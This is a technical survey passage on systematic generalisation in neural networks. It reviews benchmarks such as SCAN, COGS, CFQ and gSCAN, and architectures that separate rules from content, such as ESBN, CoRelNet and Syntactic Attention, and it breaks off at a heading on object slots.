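# Separating rules from content in neural networks: architectures, training regimes and the gains in systematic generalisation

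## Rules, content and the tests of systematic generalisation

Systematic generalisation is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of known parts and rules. Philosophers and linguists have long regarded it as a basic property of human language. Since about 2017, machine learning researchers have measured it in neural networks, mostly under the name compositional generalisation. In each experiment, they train a network on data that lacks certain combinations, then test it on those combinations.

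The standard case comes from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), which trained networks to turn short commands into sequences of actions. The training data contained "walk twice", which means WALK WALK, and the same construction with "run" and "look". It contained "jump", which means JUMP, only as a command on its own. The networks were then tested on "jump twice". A person who knows the other commands easily answers JUMP JUMP.

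That answer requires a rule and some content. A rule is an operation defined by the arrangement of its arguments, whatever those arguments are. Here the rule is that "x twice" means doing x and then doing x again. Content is the particular words, objects or values to which a rule applies, such as "walk" or "jump". The x marks a role, which is a position in a structure, and the item in that position is the filler. In the sentence "Ann thanked Bill", Ann fills the subject role and Bill fills the object role. Binding is recording which filler occupies which role. A system that stored only the set of words, without binding, could not distinguish "Ann thanked Bill" from "Bill thanked Ann".

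Nothing in the training data forces a network to learn the rule in this general form. A table with one entry for every training command fits the data perfectly but has no entry for "jump twice". Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* that "jump" never appears with an adverb in training, so a learner could rationally conclude that "jump twice" is not a valid command. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) note in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that this bias can come from the architecture, a penalty term added to the training objective, or the prior distribution of a Bayesian model. They also warn that a bias that suits the problem badly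 or constrains the learner too much makes the result worse.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then known as connectionist models, could not explain a central fact about human thought, which is that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system represents this as a formula, I(a, b, c), which contains the relation and the three people as separate parts. Any system that can build that formula can by default also build I(b, c, a), "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", because the parts and the way of combining them are the same. A network may instead represent the whole sentence as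 one pattern of activity in which no separate piece stands for Ann, so understanding the first sentence does not guarantee that it can understand the second. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument as a dilemma. If networks fail to behave systematically, they are wrong as models of the mind, and if they succeed, they merely implement a symbolic system and explain nothing new.

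Both halves of the argument drew replies. The philosopher David Chalmers observed that it rests on features that all neural networks share, so it would also rule out systematic behaviour in a network that implements a symbolic system, which everyone in the debate agreed was possible. Robert Hadley objected that a programmer can write a symbolic system that is unsystematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant this, but answer that such a system needs an extra restriction that the systematic version does not. They also distinguish producing systematic behaviour from explaining it. In a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a list of the four would produce perfect behaviour but would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and no speaker has only three. If they are right, high scores on held-out combinations can rebut the claim that networks fail to behave systematically,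 but cannot explain why a successful network had to succeed.

### New combinations, greater length, new structures

The experiments make three different demands, and a network can meet one while failing the others.

The mildest test uses a new combination of familiar items. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) require that training include item a only in contexts without b, and b only in contexts without a, while the pair "a b" remains plausible given the rest of the data. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should also understand "brown cat".

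Productivity, which is distinct from systematicity, is the ability to correctly handle inputs or outputs longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Hupkes and colleagues consider productivity in humans more controversial than systematicity, because nobody can show that a natural language contains infinitely many sentences, and human memory is limited.

A test can also require a new arrangement of structures. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) distinguishes lexical generalisation, in which a known word appears in a new position within a familiar structure, from structural generalisation, in which the sentence structure is new. If phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training, then "The cake on the table burned" requires structural generalisation. A more deeply nested sentence usually also needs a longer output, so a failure on it can come from the nesting or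 the length.

### Sequence-to-sequence networks and attention

Most of the tests use sequence-to-sequence networks, which map one string of symbols to another. An encoder represents each input word as an embedding, a vector of numbers adjusted during training. It reads the words in order and updates another vector, the hidden state, after each one. A decoder then emits output symbols one at a time, with each symbol serving as input to the next step. Networks that carry a hidden state from step to step are called recurrent. LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

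In the plainest design, all information about the command reaches the decoder through a single vector. Attention removes this bottleneck by letting each output step draw directly on every input position. It works with three kinds of vector. The position that needs information supplies a query, and every input position supplies a key, which encodes the sort of information available there, and a value, which holds the information itself. The network takes the dot product of the query with each key, a single number that grows as the two vectors align. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output is the average of the values under those weights. In matrix form, with d for the length of the key vectors:

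Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the decoder is producing its first action for "jump twice", and the scaled scores are 4 for "jump" and 0 for "twice". Softmax gives weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the output comes almost entirely from the value at "jump". The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, replaces recurrence with many layers of attention, in which each position can also draw on other positions in the same sequence.

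The source of keys and values affects how well a network separates rules from content. In the ordinary recurrent version of attention, both come from the same encoder state, which already mixes a word's identity with its surroundings. The vector for "jump" in "jump twice" therefore encodes both the action to perform and its place in the structure.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni's SCAN benchmark contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar can generate from 13 words, each paired with a sequence built from six possible actions. "Jump around right", for example, means turning right and jumping, four times. The random split uses 80% of the commands for training and the rest for testing. The length split trains on all commands that need up to 22 actions and tests on those that need 24 to 48. The add-primitive splits include one command, either "jump" or "turn left", only on its own in training,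 then test every longer command that contains it. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), added splits that recombine familiar words such as "around" and "right".

Lake and Baroni (2018) trained 180 recurrent architectures on each SCAN split, five times each. The best network for each split reached 99.8% accuracy on the random split, 20.8% on the length split, 90.3% on the "turn left" split and 1.2% on the "jump" split.

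The networks handled "turn left" better than "jump" because training gave them more evidence about how its action behaves in context. LTURN occurs in the outputs of many other commands ("walk left" means LTURN WALK), whereas JUMP occurred in a single context. Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final states by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The command nearest to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the command nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" as the same kind of command as "run", so it did not treat the two alike.

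Extra examples closed much of the gap. With 8 composed "jump" commands in training, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%; with 16 it was 77.8%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The extra examples improved coverage, the extent to which training shows each part in the positions and contexts where the test will use it. But a learner that had the rule would not need 32 demonstrations, and even networks that scored well made odd errors. One network with about 90% accuracy on the "turn left" split carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

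On the length split, Lake and Baroni tested whether networks fail because the decoder stops too soon. When they forced it to continue until the output had the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping accounts for only part of the failure.

Other standard networks surpassed these scores on the "jump" split within two years. A GRU with attention reached 12.5% and a convolutional network reached 69.2%. Specialised methods later nearly solved the split.

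### COGS

SCAN's language is tiny and has no subjects or objects. Kim and Linzen built COGS to cover more of English. The network translates a sentence into a logical form, a formula that represents who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes, roughly, cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), meaning that there is a cat and it is the agent of a smiling event. The held-out set has 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each. In one case, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and in the test as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other cases turn active verbs into passives, move a modified phrase from object to subject, or nest clauses 3 to 12 deep after training on depths of 0 to 2. Unlike SCAN's splits, all 21 cases share a single training set of 24,155 examples, so one network has to make every generalisation.

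Kim and Linzen used exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs with every token correct. Their networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kind seen in training. On the held-out set, a transformer averaged 35%, an LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions 16%. The standard deviation across runs that differed only in their random starting point was 6 to 8 percentage points, which is large relative to an average of 16%.

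The networks succeeded almost only on the lexical cases. Accuracy on the structural cases was zero or close to it, even at nesting depths of 3 to 5, which people can follow. Raising the number of example sentences per new word from one to 100 helped considerably, but only on lexical cases, and a transformer five times larger did no better. In 90.3% of the errors on deep nesting, the network ended its output too early.

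*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as filling fixed templates, which would explain why they are much easier. *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that COGS scores also depend heavily on incidental details of how the logical forms are written.

### CFQ

Designing a train-test split by hand requires guessing which gaps between the training and test data matter. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) measured these gaps instead in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Their dataset, CFQ, pairs 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, with database queries. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, becomes a query that counts matches for "M0 is a film writer".

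They generated each question by applying a sequence of rules. The individual rules are the atoms and the combinations of rules are the compounds. In their simple illustration, training might contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The atoms are the same and the compounds are new. To measure how far a training set and a test set differ, they used

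D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of item k in training and qₖ its share in the test. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which penalises any mismatch in frequency. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that what counts is mostly whether a compound occurs in training at all. For example, a compound that makes up half the test but 1% of training adds 0.34 to the sum at α = 0.1, against 0.07 at α = 0.5; a perfect match would add 0.5 in either case.

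An algorithm then searches for maximum-compound-divergence (MCD) splits, which keep atom divergence at or below 0.02 and make compound divergence as high as possible, about 0.7 on CFQ. Two kinds of transformer and an LSTM with attention scored 97–99% on a random split and 15–19% on the MCD splits, despite about 96,000 training examples. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for more than 80% of the variation in accuracy between splits (R² of 0.81 to 0.88), while the ratio of lengths between training and test accounted for 11–22%. On SCAN, divided by the same method, accuracy was between 1% and 6%. An MCD split mixes many kinds of novelty, so it is unclear from a low score which kind caused the errors.

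### PCFG SET

Hupkes and colleagues, by contrast, kept the kinds of novelty separate. The inputs in their PCFG SET are instructions for editing strings, such as "repeat A B C", which yields A B C A B C. Operations nest, so in "append swap F G H , repeat I J" the outer operation joins the results of the two inner ones. The language has no exceptions, and its letters have no meaning, so a network cannot rely on knowledge of the world. They did, though, match the lengths and nesting depths to those of real English sentences.

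On this one task they defined five tests. Two cover the demands already described, systematicity (pairs of items that never occur together in training) and productivity (sequences longer than any in training). The other three probe how a network composes. One replaces a word with a synonym and checks whether the output changes. Another compares the network's answer to a whole expression with the answer it gives when forced to work out the inner parts first. The last adds exceptions to the training data and counts it as evidence that the network has a general rule if it at first applies that rule to the exceptions, as children do when they say "goed".

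### gSCAN

In SCAN, "jump" means the same thing everywhere, but much of language depends on the situation. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces gSCAN, which includes that dependence. An agent on a grid of coloured shapes receives a command such as "walk to the small circle". Which circle counts as small depends on the other circles present. The baseline was a recurrent network with attention over both the words and the grid cells. The table gives its average exact-match accuracy over three runs.

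| Split | What training left out | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing systematic | 97.7% |
| Yellow squares | Yellow squares named by their colour | 55.0% |
| Red squares | Red squares as the target | 23.5% |
| Novel direction | Targets to the south-west | 0.0% |
| Relativity | A size-2 circle described as "small" | 35.0% |
| Class inference | "Push" with a size-3 square | 92.5% |
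| New adverb | "Cautiously", except for one example | 0.0% |
| Adverb to verb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% |
| Length | Sequences of more than 15 actions | 2.1% |

In the south-west test, the network attended to the correct grid cell, so it had located the target, but it typically walked the full distance in one direction and failed to turn. Its training had included walks west and walks south. The 55.0% average on yellow squares is nearly meaningless because the standard deviation across the three runs was 39 points.

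Ruis and colleagues concluded that methods that had succeeded on SCAN largely exploited its peculiarities. A year later, however, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* that a general-purpose transformer with attention between words and grid did well on most of the gSCAN splits.

### Identity rules

The simplest test predates all of these. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of syllables in either an ABA pattern ("ga ti ga") or an ABB pattern ("ga ti ti"), then strings made only of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The infants attended longer to strings that broke the pattern they had heard. Both patterns are rules without content, since they depend only on which positions hold the same item.

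Marcus argued that standard networks of the time could not learn such a rule for new items. This is because gradient descent changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it starts from. Suppose a network has one input unit per syllable. If "wo" never occurs in training, its unit stays at zero, the connections leading out of it never change, and what the network learns about "ga" does not transfer to "wo". SCAN's "jump" is a slightly easier version of the problem, because the word does occur in training, though only in a single setting.

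### Two familiar problems in place of one unfamiliar one

All of these tests are out-of-distribution, meaning that the training process could not have produced the test items. The guarantees of ordinary statistical learning do not apply, because they assume that training and test data come from the same source. Russin, Jo and colleagues proposed a way round this problem that does not require the network to extrapolate.

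One approach splits the prediction of each output symbol into two factors. The translation factor, p(yᵢ | xⱼ), is the probability of the i-th output symbol given a single input word alone. The alignment factor, p(j → i | x), is the probability that word j is the relevant one for output i, given the whole command x. For "jump twice", the alignment factor has to select the first word for both outputs, and the translation factor has to turn "jump" into JUMP. Training showed the alignment in "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and the translation in the bare command "jump". Only the combination is new, and if the architecture keeps the factors apart, neither part of the network has to deal with it, so each part faces an in-distribution problem.

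The argument holds only if the alignment part treats "jump" as it treats "walk". If it has access to the word's identity, "jump twice" is as new to it as to any other network. Russin and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that the method works as long as the word's grammatical role is known. Generalisation therefore depends heavily on how strictly a design keeps content out of the path that handles structure.

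The separation also doesn't help when one of the two problems, alignment or translation, is itself unfamiliar. In SCAN's length split, a command that needs 30 actions requires a longer alignment than any in the training set, whatever verb it contains. In gSCAN the difficulty is with content. A network can't learn a translation of "small" from the word alone, because the right object depends on what else is on the grid. Ruis and colleagues expected the separation approach to struggle there for much the same reason.

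## Two-stream networks: one path for the rule, one for the content

A two-stream network processes its input along two paths. One works out the arrangement, such as which positions hold the same item or which word matters next, and the other carries the particular words or images. The paths meet only through similarity scores or attention weights, so the part of the network that learns the rule receives little or no information about the content. Identity rules such as ABA are the simplest test case.

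### Comparison units wired in by hand

Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, first measured how badly standard networks do on these rules. They made three-letter strings from 12 letters, trained feed-forward and recurrent networks on half the letters and tested them on the other half. Every network classified its training strings perfectly. On new letters, the networks scored 50–55% at telling one pattern from another, where guessing gives 50%. The recurrent networks scored 0% at supplying the third letter, mostly because they predicted only letters from the training half.

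Marcus had attributed the failure to input units that are never active in training. Weyde and Kopparti tested whether this fully explained it by using the same letters in training and test but different strings, so that "ede" might appear in training and "ded" in the test. Accuracy stayed at 50%. A standard network has no built-in link between the unit for "d" in the first position and the unit for "d" in the third, so its architecture doesn't favour comparing those two over any other pair.

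To fix this, Weyde and Kopparti built the comparison into the network. For each letter and each pair of positions, a unit with fixed weights computes |x − y|, the difference between the two input units for that letter. Another unit adds these differences over the alphabet. The sum is 0 if the two positions hold the same letter and 2 if they do not, whatever the letters are. With these sums added to the hidden layer, every network classified new strings perfectly. Adding them to the input layer instead gave only 55–76% accuracy, and they could not explain the gap. To predict the third letter, they added another hand-built part that converts "same as position 1" back into the letter at that position. This raised accuracy from 0% to 100%.

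This works because the designers already knew that identity was the relation that mattered, and which input units to compare.

### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, relied more on learning. Their Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) has an encoder that turns images into vectors, a recurrent controller (an LSTM) that produces the answer, and a memory with two columns. The value column stores image vectors, and the key column stores vectors that the controller writes. A lookup searches the values and returns keys, which is the reverse of ordinary attention.

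The network takes the images of a problem one at a time. At each step t:

1. The encoder turns the image into a vector zₜ.
2. The controller updates its state, using only its previous state and the key retrieved at the previous step, and writes a new key.
3. The network takes the dot product of zₜ with every stored value, and softmax turns the results into weights.
4. The lookup returns the average of the stored keys under those weights. It attaches a confidence to each key, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the match is good.
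5. The memory gains a new row containing zₜ and the new key.

As a formula, the retrieved vector is

rₜ = gₜ Σᵢ wᵢ [kᵢ ; cᵢ]

where wᵢ is the weight on row i, kᵢ its key, cᵢ its confidence, and gₜ a learned gate between 0 and 1.

Suppose the images are a star, a moon and a star. At the third step the new star matches the first row, so the lookup returns the key the controller wrote at step 1 and a high confidence value. The controller receives no image vector, only the equivalent of "this item matches the first one", so an anchor, a leaf and an anchor would give it nearly the same input. Confidence matters at the second step, when the memory has a single row and softmax gives that row a weight of 1 however poor the match. When Webb, Sinha and Cohen removed the confidence values, accuracy on telling same from different fell to chance (50%).

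They tested the network on four tasks with a pool of 100 characters, each drawn as a small greyscale image:

- **Same/different:** decide whether two characters are identical.
- **Match-to-sample:** given a pair, choose which of two other pairs has the same relation, both being "same" or both "different".
- **Distribution-of-three:** the second row contains the same three characters as the first in any order, and the network picks the missing one from four options.
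- **Identity rules:** find the pattern in the first row (ABA, ABB or AAA) and complete the second row with it.

For each task, they withheld 0, 50, 85 or 95 characters from training and tested only on the withheld ones. When they withheld none, they tested on new problems made from familiar characters. The same/different task needs only two characters, so they withheld up to 98 for that task. ESBN scored 95% or more in every condition. The table shows results for the hardest condition of each task, averaged over ten runs.

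| Task | Characters withheld | Training problems | ESBN | Transformer | LSTM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 98 | 4 | 100.0% | 72.3% | 54.8% | 50% |
| Match-to-sample | 95 | 480 | 95.0% | 79.8% | 60.7% | 50% |
| Distribution-of-three | 95 | 360 | 99.7% | 32.1% | 34.8% | 25% |
| Identity rules | 95 | 8,640 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 25% |

The gap is much smaller when training includes more characters. With 85 characters withheld, the transformer scored between 92% and 100% on all four tasks. So ESBN's advantage is mainly that it can learn a rule from very few items, while a standard network needs a wider sample. ESBN also converged in 100 to 200 training updates, while most of the other networks took thousands or tens of thousands.

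Two further checks suggest that the controller learned something independent of the images. On distribution-of-three, the keys it wrote for the first three images were almost the same in training and test, as if they stood for "first image", "second image" and "third image". Replacing the trained encoder with a fixed random one left ESBN's accuracy about the same, whereas the transformer's fell to roughly chance in the hardest condition of every task.

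In *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) tested an earlier version of the network on a harder form of distribution-of-three. They withheld 97 of the 100 characters, so that training used a single set of three in different orders, and the network had to generate the missing image instead of choosing it. Its accuracy was still nearly perfect. But they had trained the encoder beforehand on all 100 characters, so the test characters were new only to the part of the network that learned the rule. Webb, Sinha and Cohen later trained the encoder from scratch on the training characters alone.

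### How much the normalisation step contributes

All the scores in the table depend on a step between the encoder and the rest of the network. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, had introduced it as temporal context normalisation. For each number in the image vector, the network computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ across the items of one problem, and replaces the number z with

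z′ = γ (z − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are a learned gain and shift. If one number stands for size and the three items have sizes 3, 5 and 3, the result before gain and shift is −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. Sizes 30, 50 and 30 give exactly the same result. The step keeps relations within the problem and discards absolute magnitude. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues designed it for visual analogies in which the test objects are larger, brighter or elsewhere on the screen than any in training, and it improved accuracy there considerably.

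Normalisation helped every network on all four ESBN tasks, except the PrediNet network on same/different. Without it, ESBN scored 50% on same/different even when no characters were withheld. Webb, Sinha and Cohen note that some of the networks failed to converge without normalisation and might have done better with longer training.

The formula shows why the effect is so large on pairs. If two images are identical, every number equals its mean, and both vectors become zero before the shift. If they differ, each number that differs becomes +1 in one vector and −1 in the other. Normalisation therefore does much of the comparison before the controller runs. The same holds for match-to-sample, where Webb, Sinha and Cohen normalised each pair separately, so a good share of the gain on both tasks comes from normalisation.

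Identity rules give cleaner evidence for the two streams. With 95 characters withheld from training and no normalisation, ESBN still scored 95.2%, while the best of the other networks scored 38.6%.

### CoRelNet: only the similarity matrix

ESBN has a memory, a controller, gates and confidence values, and it is not obvious which of them are needed. Kerg and colleagues (2022) removed nearly all of them in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*. Their Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet) encodes and normalises all the items, computes the dot product of every pair, and passes only the resulting table of similarities to a small feed-forward network with one hidden layer.

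Take the syllables "ga ni ga". If identical syllables have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, the matrix is:

| | ga | ni | ga |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ga** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **ni** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **ga** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"li na li" produces the same nine numbers, so a network that gets one right must get the other right. "ga ni ni" produces a different matrix, whose off-diagonal 1s link the second and third syllables. In the real network, softmax rescales each row and the similarities are not exactly 0 and 1, so the two matching matrices are only approximately equal.

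Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, point out that an ESBN lookup computes one row of this matrix, because it compares the current image with the stored ones. CoRelNet computes all the rows at once, which avoids training a recurrent network over many steps. Both models use what Webb and colleagues call a relational bottleneck, which is any mechanism that passes only the relations between items to the part that reasons. Such a bottleneck suits tasks whose answers can be predicted from the pairwise relations alone.

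Kerg and colleagues then changed one part at a time and measured accuracy on unseen shapes:

- **Adding item encodings.** When they gave the final network the encoded images as well as the similarities, accuracy fell. The extra information allowed it to fit details of the training shapes.
- **An asymmetric dot product.** A plain dot product is symmetric, and among vectors of equal length it is always highest between a vector and itself. They replaced it with (W₁zᵢ)·(W₂zⱼ), where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and accuracy fell again. The asymmetric version can reproduce the symmetric one by making the two matrices equal, but training did not find that solution. The difference was one of inductive bias.
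- **An untrained encoder.** A random encoder did about as well as a trained one, because it only had to give different images different vectors.

The last result did not hold when each character had a coloured background and the task was to compare only the shapes. Two images could then differ in colour while the correct answer was "same". The random encoder did poorly, and even a trained one often needed a strong penalty on its outputs to ignore colour. The similarity matrix keeps the rule separate from content only if the encoder has already discarded whatever is irrelevant to the comparison.

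CoRelNet also generalised to some relations that were missing from its training data. After training on rows of four items with at most two distinct characters, it was nearly perfect on rows with three. Its accuracy dropped when training omitted both the ABAA and ABAB patterns, but omitting only one of them did not cause a similar drop. New characters barely reduced its accuracy, but its accuracy on new patterns still depended on which patterns it had been trained on.

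### Relational Games

A broader comparison shows how much the advantage depends on the task. In Relational Games, the network receives a 3 × 3 grid of coloured shapes and decides whether a relation holds. Kerg and colleagues trained on pentominoes (shapes of five squares) and tested on other families of shapes. The table gives accuracy on hexominoes (six squares), averaged over ten runs. Chance is 50%, except for colour/shape, which has four possible answers.

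| Game | Relation | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Two objects are identical | 94.7% | 60.9% | 96.3% |
| Between | Three objects in a line, the outer two identical | 96.6% | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Occurs | The top object reappears in the bottom row | 96.2% | 74.3% | 95.9% |
| Xoccurs | As above, and the other two bottom objects differ | 92.2% | 63.0% | 75.1% |
| Row matching | Top and bottom rows follow the same pattern | 97.7% | 81.1% | 50.3% |
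| Colour/shape | Whether colour matches and whether shape matches | 47.2% | 31.2% | 89.1% |
| Left-of | The darker object is to the left | 99.2% | 49.9% | 96.0% |

ESBN scored nearly perfectly on its own four tasks but did not do as well on these games. On "same", the simplest game, it averaged 60.9% with a standard deviation of 18 points, while the transformer, which does not separate rules from content, scored 96.3%. CoRelNet was about level with the transformer on the simple relations but did much better on row matching, which requires comparing one pattern of matches with another. The transformer was at chance on that task.

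On colour/shape, CoRelNet did much worse than the transformer, probably because it computes a single similarity for each pair of objects, which makes it hard to distinguish "same colour, different shape" from "same shape, different colour". Webb, Frankland and colleagues list this restriction to one feature dimension as a limitation of both ESBN and CoRelNet.

CoRelNet's 99.2% on left-of is harder to explain, because the answer depends on which object is darker, a property of the objects themselves. Some information about brightness may be getting through the bottleneck. A dot product also depends on the lengths of the vectors, and the diagonal of the matrix compares each item with itself, so an encoder could pass on brightness through length. Webb, Frankland and colleagues' claim that the inner product guarantees purely relational processing therefore seems too strong.

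*Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023) applies the idea to the transformer. In an Abstractor layer, the objects supply the queries and keys, but the values are learned vectors that refer to positions and contain no information about the objects there. The output is a mixture of these position vectors, weighted by the relations between objects. Each attention head can compare a different feature, which in principle addresses the colour/shape problem. Queries and keys come from separate matrices, so the layer can represent one-way relations such as "greater than", and Webb, Frankland and colleagues report that it learned to sort objects much faster than a transformer. Using separate matrices hurt CoRelNet on same/different judgements, because a bias towards symmetric similarity suits identity rules, though it is wrong for ordering.

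### Syntactic attention

Most of the networks so far answer yes or no or pick an option, so content never has to leave its own stream. But the output for a command such as "jump twice" must contain JUMP, so the structural stream has to control the content without encoding it. Russin and colleagues designed a network, Syntactic Attention, to work this way.

For each word xⱼ the encoder produces two vectors. The content vector is mⱼ = W xⱼ, a learned transformation of that word alone. The structure vector hⱼ comes from an LSTM that reads the command in both directions, and joins the forward state just before word j to the backward state just after it. For output step i, the decoder computes

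dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ mⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ come from comparing the decoder's state with the structure vectors. Only dᵢ determines the output symbol. The attention weights thus supply the alignment factor, and the content vectors supply the translation factor.

This design keeps a word's identity out of its own structure vector, but the identity can still enter its neighbours' vectors. The structure vector for "twice", for example, includes the forward state computed just after "jump". A little content therefore enters the path that sets the attention, which may be why the results varied so much. Over 25 runs on the "jump" split of SCAN, the median accuracy was 91.0% and the mean 78.4%. Most runs were close to perfect and a few failed badly. Even the mean was above the convolutional network's 69.2%.

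Russin and colleagues then broke the separation in two ways. When they let the content stream read the whole command through its own LSTM, accuracy fell to 42.3%. When they let structural information feed directly into the output, accuracy was 88.7%, perhaps because the network learned to ignore this input. A content vector that does not depend on the surrounding words seems to be essential for this task.

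### Limiting what each stream can carry

*Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) more directly blocked the remaining leak of content into the rule path. Its network gives every word two embeddings, a "primitive" one for its content and a "function" one for its role in the command. A recurrent network reads only the function embeddings and computes attention weights, which select among the primitive embeddings to produce the output. The decoder does not receive its own previous output symbol, because that symbol would reveal which action it had just produced.

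They also limited how much information each embedding could hold by adding random noise during training and penalising large values, which prevented very long vectors from making the noise negligible. Small differences between embeddings are lost in the noise. Keeping the function embeddings of "walk" and "run" apart brings little benefit in training, since both words need the same attention pattern, and "jump" is more likely to end up beside them.

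Average accuracy on the "jump" split was 98.8%, against 14.0% for the best earlier recurrent network in their comparison. The ablations show what made the difference:

| Version | "Jump" accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 98.8% |
| No noise or penalty on the primitive embedding | 79.8% |
| Decoder receives its previous output | 68.8% |
| One embedding per word | 63.4% |
| No noise or penalty on the function embedding | 29.5% |
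| No noise or penalty on either | 14.1% |

Networks with two embeddings but no limit on the information in them did no better than the earlier networks. Two paths are therefore not enough, because training can put content into the structural one. Removing the limit from the function embedding hurt performance far more than removing it from the primitive embedding, which fits this explanation.

Li and colleagues also tested words that carry both kinds of information. In one task, the network had to put adjectives in a fixed order, so that "push blue metal small cube" became PUSH CUBE SMALL BLUE METAL. The word "rubber" appeared in only one training phrase. On new phrases with "rubber", the model scored 100% and a standard LSTM scored 2.1%. On a miniature language with 14 training examples, the model scored 95.0% on test items that used a familiar word in a new setting, above the human average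 of 82.8%. On the full test, which also included new structures, it scored 76.0% and people scored 84.3%. On a translation test, it scored 62.5% against 12.5% for the baseline, but the test had only eight sentences.

### The splits that remained unsolved

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) collected results for both models on SCAN and ran Li and colleagues' model on the maximum-compound-divergence (MCD) splits of SCAN and CFQ. A dash means they give no result.

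| Test | LSTM with attention | Syntactic Attention | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in longer commands | 0.0% | 91.0% (median) | 98.8% |
| "Turn left" in longer commands | 82.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Any verb with "right" | 30.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | 16.5% | 10.5% | 89.3% |
| Any verb with "around right" | 0.0% | 28.9% | 83.2% |
| Longer action sequences | 14.1% | 15.2% | 20.3% |
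| SCAN MCD | 6.1% | – | 2.0% |
| CFQ MCD | 14.9% | – | 7.1% |

The "around right" test, from *Rearranging the Familiar*, contains no rare word. The training set includes "walk around left" and "walk right", and the test set includes "walk around right". The difficulty is in the structural path, which has to treat "right" as it treats "left" and attend to it four times. Syntactic Attention gained little on this test, and its scores had a standard deviation of 35 points across runs. A plain transformer scored 53.3%. Li and colleagues' model scored much higher, though they used different settings for this split than for the others.

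Neither model made real progress on length, where the alignment itself is new.

On the MCD splits, the separation did harm. Li and colleagues' model scored 7.1% on CFQ, below every general-purpose network that Furrer and colleagues compared it with. Part of the reason may be the model's assumption that each output symbol translates one input word. A CFQ database query contains symbols such as SELECT that correspond to no word in the question, and Furrer and colleagues had to add placeholder words to the input to make the model run. The alignments are also less regular than in SCAN. For example, "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" becomes four clauses, one for each pairing of a director with a film. Furrer and colleagues expected few gains on MCD splits, because few test items can be solved by swapping one word for another, but that does not explain why the model scored below the ordinary networks.

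They also found that T5, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of English text, could solve the "jump" split without separate streams, with one mid-sized version reaching 99.5%. The same version scored 33.2% on "around right" and 14.4% on length, so it too handled a new word far better than a new structure. On the CFQ splits, however, it scored 31.2%, more than four times the two-stream model's score.

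## Slots for objects and modules for operations

A two-stream network keeps content out of the path that handles structure, but each stream remains undivided. Slots divide the content into interchangeable vectors that each hold one object, so a scene with a red cube and a blue ball becomes two vectors instead of one pattern that mixes them. Modules divide the rules into sub-networks that each carry out one operation, such as finding an object or checking whether one object is left of another, and larger networks reuse these modules in new combinations. Training data rarely mark where one object or operation ends and the next begins, so much of the research concerns how a network learns to divide its task correctly.

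### Competition between slots

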